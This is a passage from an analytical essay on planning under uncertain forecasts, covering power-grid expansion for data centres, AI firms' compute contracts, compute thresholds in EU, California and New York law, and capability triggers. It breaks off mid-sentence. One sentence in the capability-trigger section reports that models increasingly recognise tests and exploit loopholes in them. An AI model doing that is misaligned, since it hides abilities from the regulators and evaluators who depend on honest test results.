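The ranking also depends on how long it takes to fix a mistake. If new lines could be built instantly, the planner would pay only for the original lines and the corrections, which come to $15.5 million a year with the 80% cut-off and $27.8 million with the stochastic plan. It would then be cheaper to build little and wait. But one year of shortages costs $487 million more under the 80% cut-off than under the stochastic plan, about as much as waiting would save in 40 years. A grid operator might also delay a data centre's connection instead of cutting anyone off, and $10,000 per megawatt-hour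 may be the wrong price for that delay. At higher prices, the stochastic plan approaches the plan for all seven projects and the probabilities matter less.

The model assumes that the planner can't add power stations or new routes and that no line fails, and it takes the probabilities as inputs.

### Planning with the wrong probabilities

Planners don't know the true chance that a project will arrive, so Dong and colleagues tested the plan for each set of probabilities against every other set, in 157,212 combinations. The stochastic plan's average cost rose from $31.1 million to $37.2 million, still below the $43.6 million for building everything. The stochastic plan cost less than building everything in 82% of the combinations. Even when the planner had confused a 10% chance with an 80% chance for at least one project, its average cost was only $38.5 million.

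The same tests on a second grid used seven projects of 200 megawatts each. With correct probabilities, the stochastic plan cost $52.4 million, 29% less than the best alternative, the 30% cut-off at $74.0 million. With wrong probabilities, it cost $70.1 million, 10% less than the robust plan. On the first grid, wrong probabilities cut the saving from 29% to 15%. So on both grids, roughly half or more of the gain from using a distribution depended on having the right one.

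On the second grid, the robust plan differed from the plan for all seven projects because the worst future was one in which some projects did not arrive. This can happen because drawing power in one place can relieve a line elsewhere. Planning for the highest total demand left an average of 692 megawatt-hours unserved, compared with 113 under the robust plan.

These tests probably make the stochastic planner look better than it would in practice. Every pair of probability sets appears in both orders, so the overestimates exactly balance the underestimates across all the combinations, whereas AI forecasts since 2025 have mostly erred in one direction. The tests also never give a project a stated chance below 10%. When a shortage could cost $1.2 billion, a 10% chance is enough to justify a good part of the line. An overconfident planner who put the chance at 0.1% would have much less reason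 to build it.

### When projects succeed or fail together

To find the probability of each future, Dong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the individual projects:

$$\pi_s=\prod_i p_i^{\,z_{is}}\,(1-p_i)^{1-z_{is}}$$

Here *p_i* is the chance that project *i* arrives, and *z_is* is 1 if it arrives in future *s* and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying is correct only if the projects are independent, meaning that the cancellation of one doesn't change the probability that the others arrive. Dong and colleagues assume independence to isolate the effect of individual projects, and leave correlated projects for later work.

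A slump in AI would break the assumption because it would hit all seven developers at once. Suppose each project has a 50% chance overall, but that chance depends on AI demand. Demand is equally likely to boom or slump, and each project has an 80% chance of arriving in a boom and a 20% chance in a slump.

| Outcome | Independent projects | Shared boom or slump |
|---|---|---|
| At most one project arrives | 6% | 29% |
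| Three or four arrive | 55% | 14% |
| All seven arrive | 0.8% | 10% |

Both columns have the same average of 3.5 arriving projects and the same probability for each project. But a planner who assumes independence expects a middling number of arrivals, which is unlikely when the projects are correlated. In a slump, most of the new lines stand idle at the same time and few data centres are left to pay for them. In a boom, all the projects arrive together, which is the future in which the stochastic planner in the main example chose to accept a shortage of 12,956 megawatt-hours. The planner therefore needs a joint distribution for the projects, as with compute and efficiency earlier.

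### Models of power stations and sites

Planners face the same uncertainty when they choose power stations. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Load Uncertainty*, by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, compares two ways of planning for growth in data centres and electric transport. Deterministic planning finds the cheapest power stations for one future at a time, while adaptive planning finds first steps that suit many futures and maps later adjustments. EPRI defined a set of simplified scenarios that differ in the size, timing, location and flexibility of the new demand, and ran both methods through a long-term investment model.

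The adaptive plans had lower expected costs and better reliability, though EPRI's *Navigating Large and Uncertain Loads in Long-Term Planning* describes the reliability as "comparable". EPRI's *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty* reports that adaptive planners tend to choose a wider mix of sources, build solar power and short-duration batteries earlier, and retire dependable older plants more slowly. Keeping an old plant open for a few years is a cheap way to postpone a large decision. These results depend on the scenarios used, and EPRI stresses that adaptive planning needs good ones.

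*Powering AI Beyond the Grid* (Abdelhady, Iakovou and Pistikopoulos, 2026) models a company that wants 5 gigawatts of data centres in Texas by 2030. The company decides where in the state to build and how much generation to put on its own sites. Demand is known in advance, at 2 gigawatts in 2028, 4 in 2029 and 5 in 2030, but the price of electricity and the wait for a grid connection are uncertain.

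The stochastic planner weighs six scenarios, which combine the prices of three past years with a short or a long wait. The deterministic planner assumes the short wait and the prices of 2024, a normal year. The table shows how their plans differ under three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Deterministic plan | Stochastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Connection delays only | 64% of capacity in the south, 20% north, 16% west | 76% south, 24% west |
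| Emissions 70% lower | 6.8 GW wind, 1.5 GW solar, 0.4 GW hydrogen fuel cells | 5.0 GW wind, 2.4 GW solar, 0.6 GW hydrogen fuel cells |
| Emissions 70% lower and little land | 4.7 GW solar, 1.2 GW hydrogen fuel cells, 0.2 GW small nuclear reactors | 3.5 GW solar, 1.3 GW hydrogen fuel cells, 0.7 GW small nuclear reactors |

Uncertainty changes the best plan here, especially where land is short and reliable sources become more attractive, but Abdelhady and colleagues don't report how much money the change would save. Their deterministic planner also starts from the most favourable of the six scenarios. The average wait under their own probabilities is three months longer than in that scenario, so some of the difference between the plans may come from correcting an optimistic point forecast.

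Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, make demand uncertain but fix its average growth at 6 gigawatts a year in Texas. About 26 data centres arrive each year at random times. Their sizes average 0.225 gigawatts, with a standard deviation of 1.54 because a few are gigantic. Over *t* years, with *μ* arrivals a year, an average size *m* and a standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the total is

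$$\mathrm{Var}=\mu t\,(m^2+\sigma^2)$$

Over six years, this gives an average of 36 gigawatts and a standard deviation of about 20. Even a planner who knew the growth rate exactly would be very unsure of the total, because the projects are so lumpy. The model leaves out uncertainty about the growth rate, which would widen the range further.

Crosier and colleagues also consider a private investor in power stations. Each new plant lowers the price the investor's existing plants receive, so the investor may profit most by stopping construction while demand is still growing. A grid operator and an investor could therefore interpret the same distribution correctly and want different amounts of capacity.

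Estimates of what forecast errors cost are often one-sided. *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, by RMI, a non-profit that promotes clean energy, models a typical mid-sized utility in the American Midwest. If the utility prepares for high demand and only part of it appears, its costs are $700 million a year higher than if it had forecast correctly. The error adds $94 to $118 a year to an average household's bill, depending on which plants the utility chose. RMI assigns no probabilities to its five scenarios. It also doesn't estimate the cost of building too little, because its model can't represent that well, and a planner needs that cost to work out which quantile of demand to build for.

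### Queues full of duplicate requests

In practice, a utility starts with a queue of connection requests, not a list of probabilities. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, Arne Olson of the consultancy E3 explains that the queue overstates demand because developers can't tell where a connection will be cheap until a utility has studied the site, so they submit requests in many places at once. There may be ten requests for every one or two data centres that anyone intends to build.

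Olson compares this with ordinary growth in demand. A utility with a million customers and a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts might add 100 to 200 megawatts a year, and forecast errors for individual customers largely cancel out. A single 250-megawatt data centre exceeds a year's growth, and it either comes or doesn't. Ten of them would raise the utility's peak demand by half.

Duplicate requests also link projects, but unlike a slump, they make one project less likely when another goes ahead. If a developer applies to five utilities and builds in only one area, a data centre built in Ohio means the matching one in Indiana won't be. A national forecaster who adds up the utilities' figures will count the same data centre several times, even if each utility's own probability is right.

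Charging for a place in the queue removes many of the duplicate requests. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts, nearly three times its usual peak. After the utility introduced study fees, proof of finances and exit charges in 2025, its queue fell to 13 gigawatts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 dropped by about a third and Indiana Michigan Power's by about half. Such requirements improved the forecasts by making developers reveal which projects they meant to build. Georgia Power's list of possible projects, by contrast, still exceeded 68 gigawatts in May 2026, about four times its historic peak, and more than 60 gigawatts of that came from projects with no binding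 commitment.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, adjusts requests for power using the results of past projects. It found that large projects due between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres drew about half of the power they had requested. It now assumes a delay of 180 days and counts contracted projects at 50% of their requested load. The adjusted forecast for 2030 includes 37% of the total requested load.

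This recalibrates the forecast using real outcomes, which AI forecasters mostly lack, but the result is still a point forecast. An average of 50% could mean that every data centre draws half the power it requested, or that half draw all of it and the other half never open. The difference may be modest for the state as a whole. But if a single 3,000-megawatt site is given a line planned for 1,500 megawatts, the line would be too small if the site draws its full request and unnecessary if it never opens.

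### Forecasts that keep changing

National forecasts of electricity demand have risen steeply. Projections made from 2022 to 2024, collected in slides published by the Dallas Fed, put the growth in American data-centre demand by 2030 at between 16 and 28 gigawatts. By late 2025, utilities were forecasting about 90. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up the utilities' filings, put five-year growth in peak demand from all sources at 166 gigawatts in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), up from 24 three years earlier. Those two totals cover different five-year periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

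EPRI's revision is easier to interpret because the target year stayed the same. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, about 60% more than EPRI had projected two years before. Its scenarios range from 56 to 132 gigawatts of capacity. The high case is more than double the low one, but a planner can't tell from the scenarios how likely either is.

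In January 2026, PJM, which runs the largest American grid, lowered its forecast of summer peak demand through 2032. Power Magazine reports cuts of 2,564 megawatts for 2026, 4,414 for 2028 and 1,630 for 2031, or between 0.8% and 2.6%. PJM (2026) attributes the cuts to changes in its electric-vehicle forecast, its economic forecast and its adjustments for large loads. But PJM also raised its forecast of growth over ten years from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, as Utility Dive reports. Stricter vetting had removed doubtful projects from the near-term forecast, while expected demand in later years had risen. The near-term cuts alone would therefore mislead anyone planning a power line for 2036.

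### Are utilities overstating growth by 25 gigawatts?

Grid Strategies doubts the utilities' figure of 90 gigawatts. It notes that market analysts think data centre demand is unlikely to grow by much more than 65 gigawatts through 2030. If they are right, the utilities' forecasts are too high by 25 gigawatts, or about 40%. CIO Dive reports that London Economics International, a consultancy working for an advocacy group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, checked the American projections against chip supply. It found that they would require 90% of the world's chips through 2030, which it called unrealistic. RMI cites a bank's finding from May 2026 that more than 60% of the capacity due in 2027 was not yet under construction.

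Other analysts expect a shortage instead. Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reports a Bank of America projection that demand from data centres will exceed the capacity utilities plan to add by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030. That shortfall is hard to reconcile with the projection of 65 gigawatts of total growth. The lower projection also warrants some caution, since projections from only a few years ago were less than half as high.

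The 25 gigawatts may not be a mistake. Olson says utilities have normally forecast a little high on purpose, because building early costs less than a blackout. A utility that does this is reporting something like its 0.7 or 0.8 quantile as its forecast, which may be sensible for its own planning. But adding up many such forecasts overstates the national total, because the utilities are unlikely to all see high growth in the same year. A national estimate needs the utilities' medians or, better, their distributions.

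Official planning has moved towards ranges. E3 (2025) tells forecasters to aim for a credible range of possibilities instead of a single outcome. A federal rule, Order 1920, now requires transmission planners to study at least three plausible and diverse scenarios over at least 20 years and to revise them at least every five years. In EPRI's *Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), PJM says it intends to do this by drawing up a flexible plan that works in several futures, starting the parts that expected demand justifies, and holding the others until they are needed. This is similar to the four-year example, where the planner paid to reserve land so that it could build later. Neither the rule nor the staged plan requires a probability for each future.

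PJM has also started to publish comparisons of its past large-load forecasts with operating data, in its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026). Records of this kind would make it possible to attach probabilities to forecasts.

### Five nuclear plants and one trend line

The best-known American example of a failed electricity forecast comes from Washington state. Around 1970, forecasters assumed that demand in the Pacific Northwest would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for 20 years. At that rate, demand would double about every ten years. The region seemed certain to run short by the 1980s, so a public power agency began building five nuclear plants.

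As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts, the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. The agency finished only one of the five plants. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond default in American history, and the bonds lost nearly 90% of their value almost immediately. Some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced electricity. The forecast was only part of the cause, but without it the agency would have had little reason to start five plants.

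A predictive distribution would not necessarily have helped. Suppose annual growth had varied around the 7% average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An analyst who fitted a trend to those 20 years, and included the uncertainty in the slope and the yearly scatter, would have predicted with 90% probability that demand would grow between 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold over the next 15 years. If growth then fell to 3% a year, demand would rise only 1.6-fold, far below the interval. Because the record was long and smooth, the calculation would have made the analyst more confident in a trend that was about to end.

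The agency needed a forecaster willing to put some probability on a break in the trend, since it couldn't derive that probability from the data alone. It also needed a plan that used the probability. With a 20% chance of much slower growth, it might still have started two plants, then waited to see whether demand kept rising before committing money to the other three.

According to RMI, American utilities have historically built too much more often than too little, but demand forecasts can also be too low. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed demand in California above what planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people over two days.

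### Buying compute before the customers arrive

AI companies make a similar bet when they sign contracts for chips and data centres long before they know how much their customers will buy. Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, citing a securities filing, reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter.

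Whether Anthropic can afford $895 billion depends almost entirely on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue kept rising by 47% a quarter, the company would bring in that much within two years. At 10% a quarter it would take nearly five years, and with no growth about 13. This is a rough measure, because it ignores all other expenses and the payments are spread over a number of years. But it shows how wide a range of outcomes a forecast with a single growth rate would leave out.

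In the same quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Even a company with an excellent probability distribution for demand would sometimes buy expensive short-term compute, so the loss doesn't establish that Anthropic had planned around a point forecast that turned out too low.

Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 under a long-term contract and *k* at short notice, and that the company always buys enough to serve its customers. An unused unit wastes 1, and a missing unit costs an extra *k* − 1. By the newsvendor rule, the company should sign long-term contracts up to the quantile

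$$q=\frac{k-1}{(k-1)+1}=\frac{k-1}{k}$$

If compute at short notice costs twice as much, *q* is 0.5, and the best plan leaves the company short half the time. If it costs only 50% more, *q* is one third, and the company should expect to be short two-thirds of the time. A company that planned on a point forecast could also have a profitable quarter through luck. To judge the planning, an outsider would need to know what the company believed when it signed the contracts and which alternatives it had.

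Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken publicly of a "cone of uncertainty" around future demand. Shana Ramirez of E3 uses the same phrase in the Kleinman Center podcast and explains that it comes from hurricane forecasts. A map shows the most likely landfall inside a widening cone, and towns on either side of the projected track also prepare because the storm may turn. Amodei's phrase suggests that he thinks about demand as a range, but we can't tell from it what probabilities, if any, went into a particular contract.

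The newsvendor rule also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the error. But a company that has committed to spending far more than it earns could go bankrupt, and Olson says AI companies also see falling behind their rivals as a threat to their existence. Because the losses at both extremes are so severe, the tails of the distribution matter more to the company than the median. The freedom to delay or resell compute also matters more than the median, because it would make a large commitment less dangerous.

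Contracts of this size also affect utilities' forecasts. Once a data centre has a signed contract, a grid planner can reasonably raise the probability that it will open. But if several sites have the same AI company as their customer, a fall in that company's revenue could cancel them all, so the planner has less reason to treat their openings as independent.

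## Compute thresholds and capability triggers in regulation

Lawmakers who write a compute threshold into law rely on a forecast, even if they don't state one. The threshold places duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Because the threshold stays fixed while compute grows, the speed of growth determines how many models it will cover.

### Three laws and who can change them

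Article 51 of the *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer whose model exceeds it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

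New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers will pay for a new oversight office. Lawmakers replaced an earlier compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

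| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The Legislature | The Legislature |
| When officials must consider a change | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 |

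The European Commission can change its threshold with a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but the Legislature removed that power. New York's office can write rules to carry out the law and recommend updates to it, but the statute sets the 10^26 figure.

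Regulators who have the power to revise a threshold may not use it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mainly covers other matters, such as postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

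### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). They also forecast that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before.

They began with the total compute available and divided it among models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) begins instead with the largest training run. That run's compute is the money spent on hardware, multiplied by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, this product grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assigns compute to the other models relative to the largest, in the proportions seen since 2010, adjusts how many are near the top, and counts those above the threshold.

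Epoch AI calculated three scenarios for the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
| Median | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive one, it reaches $1 trillion by 2030 and training alone needs about 700 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. Epoch AI gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Each has an 80% interval, but the intervals leave out uncertainty about the three inputs that distinguish the scenarios: investment, the yearly number of models, and how many are near the frontier. A regulator who treats the median scenario's interval as a full forecast will therefore be overconfident.

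The two forecasts also disagree. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models at the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, which implies roughly 140 at the end of 2028. That is close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval of 45 to 148, although both teams published in spring 2025 and used the same database. The forecasts differ because the teams used different methods to project from that data, and neither team's interval fully accounts for the possibility that the other's method is better.

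### Nobody knows exactly how many models qualify today

Epoch AI has also listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, in a list that seems to end in mid-2025. It names another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be, so the true number under the same definition could have been as high as 55.

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Of the 33 models, Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only 9 and gives no figure for 8. Its estimates based on a model's test results are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 25 compute figures it gives, 12 are at most 2.2 times the threshold. Some of those 12 are based on better evidence than test results, but a regulator who relied on outside estimates would still misclassify some models.

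The list dates from mid-2025, which is too early to show which forecast is better. It contains only two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the second estimate speculative. Epoch AI's median projection was about 10 such models by the start of 2026.

Epoch AI tested its approach on older data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024 and was off by 5 models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. The test extrapolated total training compute directly, so it did not check the investment assumptions behind the scenarios. The average error also does not show whether the intervals were wide enough.

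The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI also leaves out models that aren't notable. At training compute two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run, the full number of models may be at least four times as high as its count. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the European threshold will be about four orders of magnitude below it by the end of 2028. Leaving out the less notable models could then matter more than the difference between the median and the top of the interval.

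### Staffing for 165 models or for more

The AI Act's extra duties apply to each model, so the European office's work grows with the number of models. An office that plans on Kumar and Manning's median would hire enough examiners for 165 models. If being short of an examiner is three times as bad as having a spare one, the office should instead staff for the 0.75 quantile under the newsvendor rule. That is about 210 models if the upper half of the distribution is lognormal. Planning with the interval therefore justifies about 27% more staff than planning with the median.

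The office doesn't have to hire them all now, though. If recruiting and training examiners takes a year, the office only needs to know how many models there will be in a year. Growth from 33 models in mid-2025 to 103, 165 or 306 by the end of 2028 works out to 38%, 58% or 89% a year. An office that sees 100 models today would then expect between 138 and 189 a year from now. The top of that range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with 3 times for the forecast to 2028. This assumes steady growth, and an erratic year would widen the range, but repeated one-year forecasts would still be a much safer basis for hiring than a single forecast for 2028.

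New York's office is less affected by the number of new models, because some of its work depends on the number of companies. Suppose ten large developers each submit four risk summaries a year and together release 20 models, each with its own report. The office has 60 documents to read. If the number of new models doubles, it has 80, a third more. Because developers pay the office's costs, it can also expand without waiting for a larger share of the state budget.

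In September, Spangler (2026) reported the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General had announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An office that small would need to hire more people next, whichever of the published forecasts it used.

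### A fixed threshold or one that moves

A regulator can avoid a growing list of covered models by including only those whose training compute is close to the largest so far. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. In their median forecast, 14 to 16 models qualify each year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth.

But the number is still hard to predict, even with a stable median. Epoch AI projects that between 3 and 56 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, depending on the scenario, so the highest figure is 19 times the lowest. For the fixed threshold of 10^26, the range is 61 to 528, and the highest figure is only 9 times the lowest. The moving threshold still makes staffing easier, because an office can keep enough examiners on call for an extra 40 or 50 models a year but probably not for several hundred. A regulator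 who compared only the medians would see this advantage but might hire permanent staff for 15 models and not plan for 56.

A moving threshold also makes it harder for developers to know which rules apply. A company may start training a model that would qualify and then find that a rival's larger run has raised the threshold above it, or it may misjudge the size of the largest run. California's law requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can predict coverage more easily under a fixed threshold. Verifying coverage is hard for outsiders under either kind, and under a moving threshold they also need a reliable figure for the largest run.

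The more serious objection to setting a threshold relative to the largest training run is that existing models don't become less dangerous when somebody trains a bigger one. In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would have covered only 6 of the 25 models with compute estimates. A relative threshold suits a regulator who is mainly worried about new and untested abilities, but one worried about abilities already known to be dangerous needs a threshold that stays fixed or falls.

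### Review dates

Suppose an office can supervise 80 models above 10^26 FLOP and needs a year to revise the threshold. Epoch AI's median projection reaches 80 models at the start of 2028, so a planner who uses only that projection would begin revising the threshold at the start of 2027. In the aggressive scenario, the count reaches 80 at the start of 2027, so the planner begins a year late. In the conservative scenario, the count is only 61 in 2030, so the planner could have waited for years.

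No single date suits all three scenarios, but the office can tie the review to the number of models. On the median path, that number rises from 30 to 80 in a year, so the office should start the review when it has counted 30. It could start at 20 to allow for faster growth. A yearly deadline would be a useful backstop, since the count is uncertain and officials may overlook models that developers don't disclose.

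California's yearly schedule is frequent enough for compute growth alone, since the largest training run takes 15 to 20 months to grow tenfold at the four- to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues gave. The delay between a review and a change in the law is more worrying. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the Legislature passed an ordinary bill that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028, and the largest run would by then have grown another four- to sixfold.

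### Algorithmic efficiency weakens the threshold

Training compute becomes a worse guide to ability as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate this improvement at about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold, and Epoch AI cites a similar range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The European threshold dates from 2023. If a developer needed 10^25 FLOP that year to reach some ability, and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, the compute needed *n* years later is

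$$C_n=\frac{10^{25}}{g^{\,n}}$$

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed in 2026 | Compute needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

At the central estimate, a developer in 2026 could use less than 4% of the compute to match a model that only just reached the threshold in 2023. Under the AI Act, the new model would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

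To keep covering that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold, but the central estimate doesn't show how far. By 2028, the compute needed if efficiency improves at the slowest rate is 243 times that needed at the fastest. Compute growth is far less uncertain, since five years of sixfold instead of fourfold growth yields only 7.6 times as much compute. A regulator who asked forecasters for a careful distribution of compute growth but a single figure for efficiency would ignore most of the uncertainty.

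Lowering the threshold would also add a lot of work for regulators. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Under sixfold improvement, the 2026 threshold would fall below 10^23 and cover all of them. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable, but lower it to keep covering the same ability. They can use a forecast to estimate how severe this conflict will be, but they still have to choose between the two aims.

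Compute and efficiency are probably linked too. Epoch AI suggests that faster algorithmic progress could attract more investment, because each generation of models would be more valuable, or could reduce it if abilities level off sooner. If investment rose, a regulator would face more models above the threshold in the same years that models below it became more capable.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, note that performance also improves with this inference compute. California and New York count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not compute that customers use when they run the model. Two models can therefore have the same training compute, and fall on the same side of the threshold, but differ greatly in what they can do.

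### Acting when a capability appears

A capability trigger avoids this problem because it depends on the ability itself. A regulator can require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The regulator does not have to predict when that will happen, because the rule works the same way in 2027 or 2035.

California and New York combine the two approaches. Compute and revenue determine which developers must have a risk plan. The plan must describe how the developer defines and assesses dangerous capabilities and what protections it will then apply. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025, most of them voluntarily.

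Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for governments. They say officials should abandon plans that assume slow progress if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. These triggers are concrete, but a government that waits for them may start preparing too late. For example, a testing laboratory might take a year to set up, while the danger might follow within months of the trigger.

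The government can instead start at an earlier warning level. If the ability grows *g*-fold a year and preparation takes *L* years, then

$$\text{warning level}=\frac{\text{trigger level}}{g^{L}}$$

The table applies METR's older and more recent growth rates for the time horizon to an example trigger of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work.

| Preparation time | Warning level at 3.3-fold growth | Warning level at tenfold growth |
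|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 years | 15 hours | 1.6 hours |

The government still needs a forecast, but over a shorter period than if it had to predict the date of the trigger from today. It also needs to know how long its own preparations will take, which it may be able to predict better than anything about AI.

Measurement adds more uncertainty. Both one-year warning levels are within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a government using either could not have been sure whether the model had reached it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability before any test reveals it. To be reasonably safe, a government should act once there is a substantial chance that a model has passed the warning level, even if the central estimate is still below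 it.

A choice can be clear even when the forecast is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The ministry in the earlier example should act once the probability reaches 20%, so if it needs 13 months to prepare, it should start now, whichever figure in the range is right.

### Triggers that nobody has to obey

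Governments may not act when a trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues observed that the milestones AI has already passed led to no dramatic change in policy. Officials can decide afterwards that the test was too easy or that the ability matters less than they had expected.

None of those milestones had a legal consequence attached, so they are a poor test of a binding trigger. But the triggers in the state laws bind developers only loosely. Each large developer sets its own triggers in a plan, which it can change by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its plan, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small next to Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

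A regulator could make a trigger harder to ignore by deciding in advance who will run the test, what result counts and which duty then begins automatically. But it would have to set the trigger while unsure what the capability will mean in practice, and a badly chosen trigger might impose expensive duties with no benefit. Ending the duty after six months unless officials renew it would limit that cost, and the duty would still start without delay.

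### Forecasts that depend on the policy

A rule based on a forecast can change the quantity being forecast. Export controls limit who can buy chips. A compute threshold gives developers a reason to train slightly below it, and outsiders whose compute estimates are off by a factor of two could hardly detect this. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that slower compute growth slows capability growth, a policy that restricts compute would also delay capability triggers. Epoch AI says its projections don't account for the effect of regulation.

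A regulator therefore needs a separate distribution for each policy it might choose. The expected cost of policy *a* is

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{cost}\mid a]=\sum_y P(y\mid a)\,c(a,y)$$

where *y* is the number of models and *c*(*a*, *y*) is the cost of having that many under policy *a*. The calculations in the earlier examples used the same probabilities whatever the planner did. That is reasonable for frost, because salting the roads doesn't change the weather.

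Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict chip exports, and forecasters expect 80 qualifying models with the restrictions and 250 without. If they think either decision is equally likely, their overall average is 165. An office that hires enough examiners for 165 models will have far too many if the government restricts exports and far too few if it doesn't. Much of the uncertainty is about what the government itself will do, and the government can remove it by deciding. A wide combined distribution would be honest, but two narrower distributions, one for each decision, would be much more useful to this government.

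Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, for example of how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. But the wording of the question matters a lot. Governments are more likely to restrict exports when AI is growing fast, so a forecaster told that restrictions are in place will infer that growth was fast.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose fast and slow growth are equally likely and would produce 300 and 100 models without restrictions. Restrictions reduce either number by 20%, to 240 or 80. The government imposes them in 90% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. The average number of models is then

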